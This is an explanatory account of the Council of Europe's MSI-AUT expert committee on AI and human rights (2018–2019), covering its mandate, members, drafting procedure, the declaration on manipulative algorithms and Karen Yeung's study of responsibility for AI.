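# The Council of Europe's expert committee on automated data processing and artificial intelligence (MSI-AUT), 2018–2019

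## Why the committee was created and what it was told to do (2017)

MSI-AUT was a committee of 13 experts at the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation in Strasbourg. It ran from 1 January 2018 to 31 December 2019, and its official title described its subject as the "human rights dimensions of automated data processing and different forms of artificial intelligence". Its job was to study how algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI) affect human rights and to draft standards for governments. The members met four times and produced a declaration on algorithmic manipulation, a study of responsibility for AI, a study of defamation law and a draft recommendation on algorithmic systems. The government delegates who supervised the committee approved the draft recommendation in December 2019, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged report of the 17th meeting of the Steering Committee*.

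### The Council of Europe and its committees

The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union. *Council of Europe Drawing the Lines on Algorithmic Decision Making*, a trade-press article in CPO Magazine, described it as larger than the EU, with 47 member states at the time, and as having less legal authority but a strong record of recommendations on civil liberties. Its central treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds every member state and which individuals can invoke before the European Court of Human Rights. Much of its other work is not binding, including its recommendations, which offer guidance to governments.

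According to the Council of Europe's *Annual Report 2018*, recommendations come from the Committee of Ministers, the organisation's main decision-making body, in which each member state's government has a representative. The governments' permanent representatives in Strasbourg, the Ministers' Deputies, do most of its work. On media and internet questions they rely on the Steering Committee on Media and Information Society (CDMSI), a committee of government delegates. Under its terms of reference for 2018–2019 (Council of Europe, *Steering Committee on Media and Information Society (CDMSI)*, 2017), the CDMSI steers work on freedom of expression, the media and internet governance, and oversees work on personal data protection. A Bureau of seven members prepares its full meetings. MSI-AUT was one of the CDMSI's two "subordinate bodies". The other, MSI-JOQ, dealt with quality journalism.

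Article 17 of the Statute, the organisation's founding treaty, allows the Committee of Ministers to create such committees. The Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2011)24* (2011) sets the rules for them. Steering committees plan work in a whole field and answer directly to the Committee of Ministers. Subordinate bodies answer to a parent committee and have "specific and limited tasks". Every committee needs terms of reference, which set its tasks, membership, meetings and budget. The Committee of Ministers must approve these terms, which normally run for no more than two years.

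As a subordinate body, MSI-AUT could decide little on its own. The CDMSI takes decisions by a two-thirds majority of the votes cast, but MSI-AUT could vote only on procedure. On matters of substance it had to make unanimous recommendations or, if that proved impossible, make a majority recommendation and indicate the dissenting opinions. A single member therefore could not block a text, but even all 13 members together could not adopt a standard. Their drafts went to the CDMSI, and only the Committee of Ministers could turn a draft into a recommendation to member states. MSI-AUT met in private, with a quorum of two-thirds, or nine members.

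### The study that came first

The new committee took over a subject that another expert committee, MSI-NET, had begun to study. For 2016–2017, the Committee of Ministers had asked the CDMSI to examine the human rights issues raised by algorithms and the possible consequences for regulation, and had approved MSI-NET as a subordinate body to help. MSI-NET worked on internet intermediaries, the companies that connect users to the internet, host their content or help them search it. It had to write a recommendation on those companies as well as the study of algorithms. At its first meeting, in March 2016, it chose one of its members, Benjamin Wagner, as rapporteur to draft the study and revise it after discussion. The Council of Europe published the study as *Algorithms and Human Rights* in 2018.

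MSI-NET defined an algorithm broadly, as any series of steps for turning input data into a desired output, but considered only digital algorithms that affect the public at large. It singled out three properties: algorithms automate decisions that people used to take, they find correlations in large amounts of data without necessarily establishing causes, and some of them adapt, generating new decision rules from data in ways that people may be unable to follow. The members agreed to add adaptability only at their third meeting, in March 2017, where they also backed a new structure with more attention to the concrete rights at stake, according to the Council of Europe's report of the meeting.

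Most of the study covers those rights: fair trial, privacy, freedom of expression, assembly and association, effective remedy, non-discrimination, social rights and free elections. MSI-NET argued that several of them are affected because the line between automated and semi-automated decisions is blurred in practice. A person who formally takes a decision, such as removing a post from a social network, often lacks the time, context or skill to do more than "rubber stamp" what the software has prepared. Nobody can then give the person affected a reasoned account of the decision, which weakens the right to a remedy. MSI-NET also warned that bias may lie in the data set, where inspecting the algorithm alone will miss it. On elections, it cited an experiment in which Facebook showed some users how many of their friends had voted. Those users were 0.39% more likely to vote, and the researchers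 attributed about 340,000 extra votes to the single message.

MSI-NET was cautious about regulation. It knew of cases where direct control worked, such as in Australia and New Zealand, where developers of slot machines must submit their algorithmic systems to a regulator before offering the machines to consumers. But it doubted that such licensing would carry over to the many other areas of life where algorithms operate. Regulators might not yet have the expertise to write good standards, and their attempts could themselves raise human rights concerns. MSI-NET concluded that "regulatory restraint" was right for the time being and that transparency and accountability were better first steps than direct regulation. It did not expect companies to publish their source code, which they protect as proprietary and which may explain little about a machine-learning system. It suggested that they disclose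 selected facts, such as the variables used, the optimisation goals and the training data.

Although MSI-NET urged restraint, it gave states the task of devising accountability mechanisms rather than leaving the matter to industry, and several of its nine conclusions are demanding. Public bodies should answer for decisions that they base on algorithms, and should assess the human rights impact before using algorithmic decision-making in any area of public administration. MSI-NET also called for the development of certification and auditing, and concluded that states should not impose a general duty on intermediaries to monitor content by automated means. In the ninth conclusion, it recommended that the Council of Europe continue exploring the subject with a view to standard-setting instruments for member states. MSI-NET agreed to include this proposal at its last meeting, in September 2017,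 according to the Council of Europe's *MSI-NET 4th meeting* (2017). New standards are compatible with restraint if they take the form of a recommendation, which regulates no company directly.

### From the study to a mandate

In June 2017, the CDMSI discussed its work for the next two years. Its delegates spoke of misinformation, hate speech, media literacy and the safety of journalists, and stressed that AI, algorithms and emerging technologies were particularly important, according to the Council of Europe's *12th meeting of the Steering Committee on Media and Information Society* (2017). They unanimously agreed that they needed expert committees to support them. They also welcomed the draft algorithms study and wanted its conclusions to set out policy objectives for states.

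The delegates had limited influence over what came next. In October Jan Kleijssen, the Council of Europe director responsible for the information society, told the CDMSI Bureau that the Committee of Ministers now gave steering committees their terms of reference. Previously, the committees had drafted their own and submitted them for adoption. Kleijssen thought it more efficient to let steering committees comment first, as they would for 2020–2021. The Council of Europe's *Report of the 12th meeting* (2017), which records this exchange, also mentions Swiss proposals to make internet governance more visible in the CDMSI's terms and to add some deliverables. It does not list the deliverables, so the origin of MSI-AUT's individual tasks remains unclear.

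At the same meeting the Bureau emphasised that the algorithms study left "all options open" on follow-up. It also suggested rephrasing the study's eighth conclusion because the term "institutional arrangements" alluded to regulation, which might not be the intention. The published conclusion uses the phrase "institutions, networks and spaces".

The Council of Europe's *1300th meeting of the Ministers' Deputies (21-23 November 2017)* (2017) confirms that the Deputies adopted the organisation's programme and budget for 2018–2019 at that meeting. MSI-AUT's terms of reference date from the same meeting. The committee's own copy has no adoption date, but the Council of Europe's *Terms of Reference of the CDCJ for 2018-2019* (2018), another committee's extract from the same document, CM(2017)131, gives one. The Deputies thus ordered a follow-up to the algorithms study two weeks before the CDMSI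 finished with the study itself, at its meeting of 5–8 December. The Council of Europe's *Draft Annotated Agenda* (2017) for the CDMSI meeting invited delegates to take note of the study and forward it to the Committee of Ministers. The agenda provided for discussion of MSI-AUT's terms of reference but no decision on them.

### Three tasks

The Council of Europe's short mandate, *Committee of Experts on Human Rights Dimensions of Automated Data Processing*, sets out three specific tasks. The CDMSI, the parent committee, had the same three tasks in its terms of reference, so it was answerable for the results.

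The first task was to prepare follow-up to the MSI-NET study "with a view to the preparation of a possible standard setting instrument". This wording stays close to MSI-NET's ninth conclusion but adds the word "possible". Read strictly, it did not oblige MSI-AUT to draft a standard. By contrast, in the same set of documents the Committee of Ministers told the CDMSI to prepare a draft recommendation on quality journalism. After MSI-AUT's first meeting, in March 2018, the Council of Europe's *First meeting of the MSI-AUT on algorithms and artificial intelligence* announced that the committee would prepare "a standard-setting instrument" by the end of 2019, without the word "possible". By April the CDMSI Bureau expected two texts from this task, a declaration and a recommendation.

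The second task was a study of new digital technologies and services, "including different forms of artificial intelligence", and their effect on fundamental rights. It was meant to guide future standard-setting, so it committed governments to even less than the first task. Like the first, it followed up on work by MSI-NET, whose earlier study had listed big data, machine learning, AI and the internet of things as themes needing more detailed research. The CDMSI kept a narrower part of the subject for itself, with tasks that included hearings and thematic reports on AI and freedom of expression.

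The third task seems out of place among the others. MSI-AUT was to study a possible standard-setting instrument on liability and jurisdiction in civil and administrative defamation cases. Part of the problem was "libel shopping", in which a claimant sues in whichever country offers the best chance of winning. The general description of the committee's work also covered how civil and administrative defamation laws relate to criminal defamation.

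The Council of Europe's *Report of the 13th meeting* (2018), from April 2018, records the CDMSI Bureau's explanation for giving the defamation task to a committee on algorithms. The Bureau reasoned that algorithms would be "instrumental in the defamation phenomenon" and that the subject called for experts with some technical knowledge and a global orientation. The second reason is more convincing than the first. Online publication crosses borders, so people used to thinking about the internet as a whole would be useful. But which court may hear a claim, and under which country's law, are legal questions that arise whether or not an algorithm has spread the statement. The Bureau's explanation also came five months after the Committee of Ministers assigned the task in November 2017, so it is weak evidence of what governments had in mind at the time.

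### Money, guests and members

The committee had few resources for its three tasks. It could hold two meetings a year of two days each, or eight days over its two years. Its annual meeting budget of €34,100 had to cover travel and daily allowances, interpretation, translation and printing. The Secretariat, the Council of Europe staff who organise meetings and prepare papers, could give it half a grade A post (administrators) and half a grade B post (assistants). The CDMSI had €135,300 a year for its full meetings, another €19,000 for its Bureau, and three posts in each grade. Money was a worry across the organisation. In October 2017, Kleijssen had warned the Bureau that one member state had not paid the rest of its contribution for that year, and that terms of reference and work programmes would suffer if this continued.

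Many outsiders could attend without a vote and at their own expense. The list of participants included the European Union, the five observer states (Canada, the Holy See, Japan, Mexico and the United States), the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe, UN agencies, civil society, academia and the private sector. Non-member states in a neighbourhood partnership with the Council of Europe could send observers. Under the 2011 Council of Europe resolution, a committee may vote on a proposal from a participant or observer if a member sponsors it. MSI-AUT voted only on procedure, so this mattered less there than the chance to comment on drafts.

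The CDMSI designated seven of the 13 members, who were government or member states' representatives. The Secretary General, who heads the organisation, appointed the other six, who were independent experts. The Council of Europe paid all 13 members' travel and subsistence. Other member states could send representatives at their own cost. A Council of Europe (2011) reform paper had permitted mixed committees of this kind. It had also permitted committees with an expert from every government, which it suggested for work such as preparing a new legal instrument. The membership had to reflect a fair geographic distribution and take account of gender equality, and the committee had to appoint one of its members as Gender Equality Rapporteur. To fill the seven state seats, the Bureau had decided in October to collect names and CVs from CDMSI delegations and put a proposal to the December meeting.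 It wanted people who could do the substantive work and knew how the Council of Europe drafts its texts.

The six independent experts, by contrast, were to have recognised expertise in "freedom of expression and independence of the media online and off-line". The terms of reference did not require knowledge of computer science or AI, although the Bureau had referred in October to six "technical experts". The criterion makes sense for an offshoot of a media committee, and it suited the defamation study well. It was a poor match for a study of AI and the whole range of human rights, from fair trial to social benefits, unless the Secretary General chose people whose knowledge went well beyond the media.

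## Who sat on the committee and how it organised its work (2018)

The Secretary General looked beyond the media when filling the six independent seats. Of the six people who appear to have held them, only two had posts centred on media or free expression: Wolfgang Schulz, director of a media research institute in Hamburg, and Gabrielle Guillemin, a lawyer at ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression. The other four were a professor of informatics, a philosopher of information, a computer security researcher, and a legal scholar who also worked on ethics and informatics. The table lists all 13 members' posts at the time of the first meeting, as given in the Council of Europe's *Participants* (2018), and the number of meetings each attended.

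| Member | Post in March 2018 | Country on the list | Role in the committee | Meetings attended (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jorge Cancio | International relations specialist, Federal Office of Communications | Switzerland | | 4 |
| Natali Helberger | Professor of information law, University of Amsterdam | Netherlands | | 2 |
| Luukas Ilves | Deputy director and senior fellow, Lisbon Council (a think tank) | Estonia | Chair | 4 |
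| Tanja Kerševan Smokvina | Visiting lecturer, University of Maribor; senior consultant, Media Governance Institute | Slovenia | Gender Equality Rapporteur | 2 |
| Joe McNamee | Executive director, European Digital Rights | Ireland | Later co-rapporteur for the recommendation | 4 |
| Evgenios Nastos | Head of unit for information, Ministry of Digital Policy, Telecoms and Media | Greece | | 3 |
| Pierluigi Perri | Professor of computer law, University of Milan | Italy | Rapporteur, later co-rapporteur, for the recommendation | 3 |
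| Abraham Bernstein | Professor of informatics, University of Zurich | None | | 4 |
| Luciano Floridi | Professor of philosophy and ethics of information, Oxford University | None | | 1 |
| Gabrielle Guillemin | Senior legal officer, ARTICLE 19 | None | | 1 |
| Seda Gürses | Postdoctoral fellow in computer security, Catholic University of Leuven | None | | 2 |
| Wolfgang Schulz | Professor of law, University of Hamburg; director, Hans-Bredow Institute for Media Research | None | Vice-Chair | 4 |
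| Karen Yeung | Professorial fellow in law, ethics and informatics, University of Birmingham | None | Rapporteur for the AI study | 4 |

### Who represented a state

The division into state-designated members and independent experts is an inference, because the official list, the Council of Europe's *Committee members* (2018), has no separate headings for the two groups. The Council of Europe's *Composition of the Committee of experts on media pluralism* (2015), the list for an earlier CDMSI committee, does have a heading for member states' representatives. But the MSI-AUT list gives a country for seven members and none for the other six, which matches the numbers in the terms of reference.

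Other evidence supports this reading. McNamee has Ireland beside his name although European Digital Rights has its office in Brussels, and Bernstein has no country beside his although he taught in Zurich, so the country does not simply show where a member worked. The Council of Europe's *Meeting report* (2019) from September describes McNamee and Perri as members "elected in respect of" Ireland and Italy. In its report of the CDMSI Bureau's April 2018 meeting, the Council of Europe identified Ilves and Kerševan Smokvina by country but Schulz by his university. Cancio and Nastos worked for their governments. Helberger is the only one of the seven for whom the pattern is the sole evidence.

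The CDMSI's Bureau was to propose seven names in December 2017, which the CDMSI could reject. The Bureau also wanted the CDMSI to elect substitutes in case a member had to leave after changing jobs, according to the Council of Europe's report of the Bureau's October meeting. The December agenda, in the Council of Europe's *13th meeting* (2017), lists a paper with the candidates' CVs and the Bureau's proposal. The same 13 names appear on the participant lists of all four MSI-AUT meetings, so no substitute took a seat.

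The phrase "government or member states' representatives" in the terms of reference described the seven only loosely, since at the start only Cancio and Nastos had government posts. The other five were two professors, a lecturer who also worked as a consultant, the deputy director of a think tank and, for Ireland, the head of European Digital Rights, a network of groups that campaign for civil rights online. States had chosen specialists, as the Bureau wanted, so few people on the committee could judge from experience what a ministry would accept. Government delegates in the CDMSI made that judgement later, when the drafts reached them.

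Some members changed jobs during the two years. By March 2019 McNamee had left European Digital Rights and was working as a consultant. By September 2019 Gürses was an assistant professor in Delft, and Kerševan Smokvina had become a state secretary in Slovenia's Ministry of Culture, making her the third government official on the committee. She and Nastos missed the committee's last meeting, held that month, so Cancio was the only government official among the members who settled the final text of the recommendation.

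The committee drew its members from a narrow part of the Council of Europe's territory. Six of the seven state seats went to EU countries and the seventh to Switzerland. The independent experts also worked in Switzerland or the EU, which then included the United Kingdom. No member came from a state such as Turkey, Ukraine or Russia. Five of the 13 members were women.

### The first meeting, 6–7 March 2018

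MSI-AUT first met in Strasbourg on 6 and 7 March 2018. Its secretary, Charlotte Altenhöner-Dion, explained how expert committees work. She had also been secretary of MSI-NET, so she knew the algorithms study that the new committee had to follow up. According to the meeting report, the Council of Europe's *Rapport de réunion* (2018), the members then introduced themselves and described what they saw as the main human rights issues.

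The members unanimously elected Ilves, who held a state seat, as chair and Schulz, who held an independent seat, as vice-chair. Both ran unopposed. The members also appointed Kerševan Smokvina as Gender Equality Rapporteur. The Council of Europe's *Elections of the Bureau of the CDMSI* (2017) reproduces the rules for such posts. The term is one year, the committee may renew it once, and the chair normally keeps the right to vote. Ilves and Schulz's first year ended in March 2019. The agenda for that month's meeting had no item for renewing their terms, but both were still in office in September.

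The members decided to discuss AI's main properties, including interactivity, autonomy and the ability to learn, rather than define it. The decision arose from the committee's second task, the study of new digital technologies. It avoided a long argument over a contested term, but it also left open which systems the committee's work covered. That matters less in a study than in a recommendation, because governments need to know what a recommendation applies to.

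The committee then narrowed the broad second task. Yeung had brought an outline for a study of the concept of responsibility and what it means when AI systems make decisions. The members considered her proposal and made her rapporteur. Others were to contribute, especially on the media and freedom of expression.

For the first task, the follow-up to the algorithms study, the members considered a proposal for two texts. One was a document, possibly a declaration, on the power of algorithmic processes to manipulate the media, democratic processes and how people form opinions. It would draw on Articles 9 and 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protect freedom of thought and freedom of expression respectively. The other was a recommendation on the human rights effects of algorithms in the public and private sectors, with Perri as rapporteur. Together with the two studies, this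 made four texts, which the Council of Europe calls "deliverables", from three tasks.

The recommendation was planned before the members had met. The Council of Europe's draft agenda of 21 February already listed "a recommendation" among the expected texts, although the terms of reference mentioned only a "possible" instrument. The declaration was not in the draft agenda or in the roadmap attached to the report of the first meeting. The report gives no reason for adding it, but a short political statement could be finished sooner than a recommendation, which would take until the end of the mandate. The Committee of Ministers adopted the declaration on 13 February 2019, according to the Council of Europe's web page for the committee, *MSI-AUT Committee of experts on Human Rights Dimensions of automated data processing*.

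The defamation study had no rapporteur. The Secretariat explained its background and purpose, and the members agreed to have an outside expert write it. This suggests that they too thought the subject fit the committee poorly, although they did not say so.

Other parts of the Council of Europe were also working on AI. Clementina Barbaro, from its unit for cooperation on justice reform, told MSI-AUT's members about plans for guidelines on AI in the courts by the end of 2018. In April the Secretariat told the CDMSI Bureau that it would list all the organisation's AI activities, because the different services' work overlapped so much.

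### How a draft moved through the system

The members decided to start on all the texts at once. Each text began with an outline. Perri and Yeung were to ask the other members for views on their outlines before writing.

The next step was a full draft, not always written by a member. Yeung wrote the AI study, and the Secretariat was to produce the first draft of the declaration. The Council of Europe's *Meeting report* (2018) from the second meeting records that an outside consultant, Emeric Prevost, drafted the defamation study, and that another, Julia Powles, wrote the first version of the recommendation because Perri was unexpectedly unavailable. A news item, the Council of Europe's *MSI-AUT experts examined the human rights impact of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2018), credits "rapporteurs" with all four drafts. The committee's own papers are more detailed and indicate that Yeung's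 was the only first draft by a member.

The members then discussed the draft at their next meeting and agreed on changes. They met twice a year, so they had to do almost all the writing between meetings.

The roadmap scheduled a meeting of the CDMSI Bureau about a month after each MSI-AUT meeting, and a full CDMSI meeting about two or three months after it. The Bureau heard how the work was going and advised on it. At the full meeting, government delegates could comment on the drafts, which the drafter then revised for the next round.

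In April 2018 the Bureau supported the plan for two texts, but wanted the recommendation to address people's freedom to form an opinion, which technology could manipulate. It also wanted the recommendation to cover the benefits of algorithms as well as the harm, and suggested replacing "negative human rights impacts" in the title with "opportunities and challenges". MSI-AUT followed the advice only in part. The final title refers to "human rights impacts", without "negative" or "opportunities". The committee could decline such suggestions, but it had good reason to take them seriously because the CDMSI would have to approve the text.

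MSI-AUT discussed drafts of the recommendation at three meetings, drafts of the two studies at two meetings and the draft declaration at one. At the last meeting, in September 2019, the members went through the recommendation line by line and agreed on it by consensus. They could still object in writing to the most debated paragraphs until 29 September, but none did, so MSI-AUT had no dissenting opinions to pass on to the CDMSI.

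The CDMSI then held one more round of comments, without the experts. It sent the draft to its delegations on 5 November and asked for responses by 24 November, before its meeting on 3–5 December. These dates come from the Council of Europe's *Opinion on the draft recommendation on the human rights impact* (2019), the response from the organisation's data protection committee.

The Secretariat drafted a report of each meeting and sent it to the chair and vice-chair, then to all the members, who had five full working days to comment. If nobody did, the report became final and went to the CDMSI for information. The report of the first meeting mentions only "five days", but the later ones specify working days and call the procedure established practice. Another CDMSI committee, MSI-INF, was still using the same procedure in 2023, according to the Council of Europe. The reports set out conclusions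 and rarely mention who argued for what.

### The calendar and attendance

The committee followed the March 2018 roadmap closely. The table compares the planned and actual dates. It also gives the number of members present, counted from the participant lists, and the numbers of women and men recorded in the meeting reports.

| Meeting | Date in the roadmap | Actual date | Members present (of 13) | Women and men recorded |
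|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6–7 March 2018 | 6–7 March 2018 | 11 | 10 and 20 |
| Second | 25–26 September 2018, to be confirmed | 17–18 September 2018 (also given as 18–19) | 10 | 16 and 14 |
| Third | March 2019 | 18–19 March 2019 | 8 | 10 and 16 |
| Fourth | September 2019 | 23–24 September 2019 | 9 | 12 and 18 |

The report of the second meeting gives the dates as 18–19 September on its first page but 17–18 September on its participant list. The news item also gives 17–18 September, so the earlier dates are probably right. The Council of Europe's *CDMSI Plenary Meetings* confirms that the CDMSI's own meetings took place in the months set in the roadmap.

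The committee also kept to its planned order of work. Under the roadmap, the members were to discuss first drafts in September 2018 and, if possible, finish both studies in March 2019, leaving mainly the recommendation for the last meeting. In March 2019 they asked for the studies to go to the CDMSI's June meeting. By September the Council of Europe had published both, and only the recommendation remained.

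Six members attended all four meetings: Bernstein, Cancio, Ilves, McNamee, Schulz and Yeung. Floridi attended only the first and Guillemin only the last. According to the list in the Council of Europe's *Meeting report* (2019) from March, eight members attended the third meeting, one short of the quorum of nine. The report does not mention the shortfall, and the list may be incomplete, since it has 25 names apart from the Secretariat while the report gives a total of 26 people. If the list is right, the committee discussed the recommendation and sent on both studies without a quorum.

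The figures for women and men cover everyone at the meeting except the Secretariat, so they are a poor guide to the balance among the members. At the third meeting, 10 of the 26 people counted were women, but Yeung was the only woman among the eight members listed.

### Guests without a vote

Guests outnumbered members by roughly two to one at every meeting. Visiting state representatives partly made up for the narrow geographic range of the membership. Turkey and Moldova, which had no seat, sent representatives to all four meetings. Turkey's came from its broadcasting regulator and Moldova's mostly from its data protection authority. Finland sent someone to three meetings, Austria to two, and Denmark, Italy, Romania and Switzerland to one each. Mexico attended twice as an observer state, and Morocco took part in the last two meetings.

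The European Commission and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, attended every meeting. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights missed only the second. Google and Microsoft each came to three meetings, and Microsoft sent two people to the last. Deutsche Telekom, Reporters Without Borders and EuroISPA, which represents internet service providers, came only to the first meeting, and Amnesty International came only to the fourth. Unusually, ARTICLE 19 had a member on the committee, Guillemin. When she could not come to the second and third meetings, a colleague attended as a participant.

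The participants had no vote, but this mattered little because the committee voted only on procedure, and they did take part in the drafting. In September 2018 "members and participants" agreed to clarify the purpose of the recommendation in its preamble. A year later the committee worked comments from both groups into the final text. But the reports do not attribute any particular change to a participating company, campaign group or government, and being listed as a participant does not prove that any of them influenced the text.

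At the second meeting, which Google and Microsoft attended, members and participants repeated their view that the recommendation should be "innovation-neutral" while drawing attention to specific risks. The companies clearly had an interest in such wording, but members had already stressed in March that innovation and human rights were compatible, and in April the CDMSI Bureau had asked for more attention to the benefits of algorithms. Google also attended the March meeting and may have encouraged the idea from the start, though the committee and the Bureau had their own reasons to adopt it.

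## The declaration and the two studies (September 2018 to September 2019)

### The declaration on manipulation

The committee finished the declaration first. At their second meeting, in September 2018, the members discussed a draft and agreed to narrow it to four messages, according to the Council of Europe's report. These were that the use of data created problems beyond privacy and personal data protection; that the pooling of data changed everyone's surroundings, including those of people who gained nothing from the technology; that the possible manipulative effects of algorithms needed more research; and that the rules protecting fair elections needed to be reviewed, since they might no longer be effective. The CDMSI amended and approved the text in November, and the Committee of Ministers adopted it without change on 13 February 2019.

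The Council of Europe's *Declaration by the Committee of Ministers on the manipulative capabilities* (2019) argues that data collection can lead to a loss of independent judgement. Everyday devices collect far more data than most people realise, and developers use it to train machine-learning systems that rank search results and predict or shape people's preferences. These systems can infer intimate details from readily available data, which lets their operators sort people into categories and aim messages at their individual weaknesses. The systems can also influence emotions and thoughts, "sometimes subliminally". The ministers conclude that such finely targeted persuasion may affect people's "cognitive autonomy", their ability to form opinions and take decisions for themselves. They see democracy and the rule of law at stake as well as individual rights, because both rest on the belief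 that people are "independent moral agents".

The last step is the weakest because the ministers cite no experiment or case, and they call the effects "underexplored" while warning of a "growing threat". The Facebook voting experiment that MSI-NET cited gives them some support, but it used an open message about friends' voting, which is very different from subliminal control.

The Committee of Ministers encourages governments to do five things:

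- give the problem attention at senior level, since it tends to fall between the mandates of different authorities
- consider protection related to data that goes beyond existing ideas of privacy
- hold public debates on where persuasion becomes manipulation
- put effective legal guarantees in place against manipulation
- teach people how much data their devices generate and how others use it

Digital Watch's summary of the published draft, *Council of Europe drafts Declaration on the Manipulative Capabilities of Algorithmic Processes*, lists only the last four, so the call for senior attention may have been added later.

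The third and fourth requests are hard to separate. Under the declaration, manipulation may be influence that is subliminal, that exploits vulnerabilities or cognitive biases, or that encroaches on the independence of a person's decisions. Read literally, the second category would cover much ordinary advertising, such as a price of €9.99. The ministers left it to public debate to decide where persuasion becomes manipulation, and until that is settled, it is unclear what a legal guarantee would prohibit.

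The text is more specific on elections. Voters should have access to comparable information across the political spectrum and should know about "political redlining", in which campaigns address only the people they are most likely to influence. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, later quoted this passage in a joint report on digital technologies and elections. Other passages deal with industry, academic research, independent media and the benefits of the technology, so the adopted text covers much more than four messages.

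### Yeung's study of responsibility

Part of the declaration closely resembles the committee's study of AI. Yeung (2019), in *Responsibility and AI*, also writes that systems which optimise a goal for a whole population "inevitably prioritise certain values over others", which benefits some groups and harms others. The members discussed her first draft at the same September meeting as the declaration, so the passage in one text probably came from the other. Her example is a navigation service that finds each driver the fastest route but exposes residents along it to noise and fumes without consulting them.

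In September the members asked Yeung to look beyond profiling and tracking, for instance at deep fakes, and to say more about freedom of expression and unequal access to technology. They wanted human rights to remain the main subject, and they wanted concrete suggestions for policy makers that took account of institutions' resources. In March 2019, according to the Council of Europe's report of the third meeting, they asked for a short summary, because policy makers were most likely to read that part. They wanted it to explain, among other things, why she wrote of "harms, wrongs and violations".

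Yeung's reason is that an AI system can do two kinds of damage. It can cause tangible harm to health, property or the environment, and it can violate a protected human right. Either can occur without the other. In 2016 Facebook removed a famous photograph of a naked nine-year-old girl fleeing napalm in the Vietnam War. Yeung regards this as a violation of freedom of expression that did no substantial tangible harm. A self-driving car that injures a wild animal does harm but violates no human right. If the car kills a pedestrian, she counts both a tangible harm and a human rights violation. She uses "wrongs" more loosely, for wrongful treatment in general.

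The distinction determines what a victim has to prove. Responsibility for a rights violation is "strict", meaning that nobody has to show fault once a violation is clear. For tangible harm, there are several legal models, and a society has to choose among them. On Yeung's account, Facebook would be responsible for the missing photograph even if software had removed it and its designers had not foreseen this.

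This conclusion depends on Yeung's assumption that national law obliges companies to respect human rights, since the European Convention on Human Rights itself binds states. Article 10 of the Convention also permits interference with expression if the interference is lawful, serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate. Someone must therefore judge the removal against those tests before strict responsibility applies. Deciding whether a violation occurred is often harder than deciding fault, which is the only one of the two questions that Yeung's rule settles.

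Responsibility can also be "historic" or "prospective". Historic responsibility concerns who answers for what has happened, while prospective responsibility consists of duties to prevent bad outcomes. Yeung objects that the technology industry's voluntary ethics codes deal only with prospective responsibility. They set out what a designer's role requires but rarely name anyone who must compensate a victim, and no outside body can punish a company that ignores them.

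### The argument that nobody is in control

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly answer for a machine that acts on its own. Yeung takes the argument from a 2004 article by Andreas Matthias, who held that people are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives. He argued that the makers of learning machines increasingly lack that knowledge and control. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large matrix of numbers that nobody can interpret directly. A system that continues to learn in use keeps changing, and it has to make some errors to improve. Matthias concluded that blaming the makers would be unjust, which leaves a "responsibility gap".

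Yeung replies that Matthias relies on a theory of morality that looks almost entirely at the person who acted. Courts also consider the victim and everyone's interest in being safe. They can order a manufacturer to pay for harm caused by a defective product without finding it at fault. This answers Matthias well on compensation, but less well on blame. Matthias himself had called for legislation to deal with the gap, so their positions are closer than Yeung's criticism suggests.

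### One crash under several models

Yeung compares four broad models for allocating responsibility: intention or culpability, negligence, strict responsibility and mandatory insurance. Her main example is a fatal crash involving an Uber car in 2018. In her account, the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes when its software misclassified a woman pushing a bicycle, with shopping bags on the handlebars, as another vehicle and therefore predicted that she would take evasive action. The software corrected the mistake and returned control to the driver only seconds before the collision, too late for the driver to prevent it.

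Yeung applies negligence and product liability to the crash. The table applies the other models, using her definitions, and splits strict responsibility into three forms.

| Model | What someone must show | Result for the Uber crash |
|---|---|---|
| Intention or culpability (the core of criminal law) | A free choice to act, with actual knowledge of the relevant facts | The developers probably escape, unless they knew of the danger and went ahead |
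| Negligence | A foreseeable risk and a failure to take reasonable care | Depends on how one describes the risk |
| Strict liability for a product | A defect that caused the harm | Depends on what counts as a defect |
| Strict liability for a dangerous activity | Harm from an activity for which the person is responsible | The owner or operator pays, if national law puts self-driving cars in this category |
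| Strict responsibility for a rights violation | A violation of a protected right | Yeung counts the death of a pedestrian as a violation of the right to life, but a company answers for it only if national law gives it that duty |
| Mandatory insurance | Harm from the technology | An insurer or a fund compensates the family, even if nobody can identify the firm at fault |

Under negligence, the result depends on how one describes the risk, and Yeung, drawing on the legal philosopher John Oberdiek, points out that any risk can be described in countless ways. The developers could hardly have foreseen that the software would mistake a woman with a bicycle and shopping bags for a car, but they could easily have foreseen that it would sometimes misclassify an unusually shaped object and that someone might die as a result. The more general description favours the victim. It also seems fairer, because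 otherwise a developer could escape liability by describing each accident in enough detail to make it unique.

Harm also becomes easier to foresee with experience. When a technology is new, nobody knows exactly how it will behave, so its first victims may have the weakest claims. Yeung therefore asks whether companies should be free to release risky systems without the kind of strict controls that apply to new medicines.

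Product liability requires proof of a defect rather than a lack of care. The car arguably had no defect, since it worked as its designers intended, but if "defective" means unfit for its purpose, a car that cannot recognise a pedestrian is clearly defective. The choice of liability model also affects the standard by which a court judges the car. People often compare self-driving cars with human drivers, but Yeung points out that one could instead treat their makers like other manufacturers, whom European law generally holds strictly liable for defects.

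Each model strikes a different balance between people's freedom to act and the safety of those they may hurt, and Yeung leaves the choice of model to democratic politics. That is reasonable, but it gives a ministry less help than the committee had wanted. As Yeung acknowledges, the models also come from Anglo-American law, in which she trained. Most Council of Europe states have civil law systems, so their lawyers would have to adapt the comparison to their own law before using it.

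### Many hands, and the human in the loop

The crash was more complicated than it looks, because "the developers" are many people. Political philosophers call this the problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to say who is to blame. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. In an AI system, some people design the model and the algorithms, and others collect or label the training data. A company then uses the product in settings the designers do not control. After release, software updates can change how the whole system behaves.

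Yeung thinks the law can cope with this better than moral philosophy can. Courts have long dealt with cases involving several defendants, and many legal systems have rules for them. Victims can also receive compensation before the companies agree on how much each will pay. For human rights violations, she puts more weight on prevention, because many of them cause no tangible damage that a court could repair.

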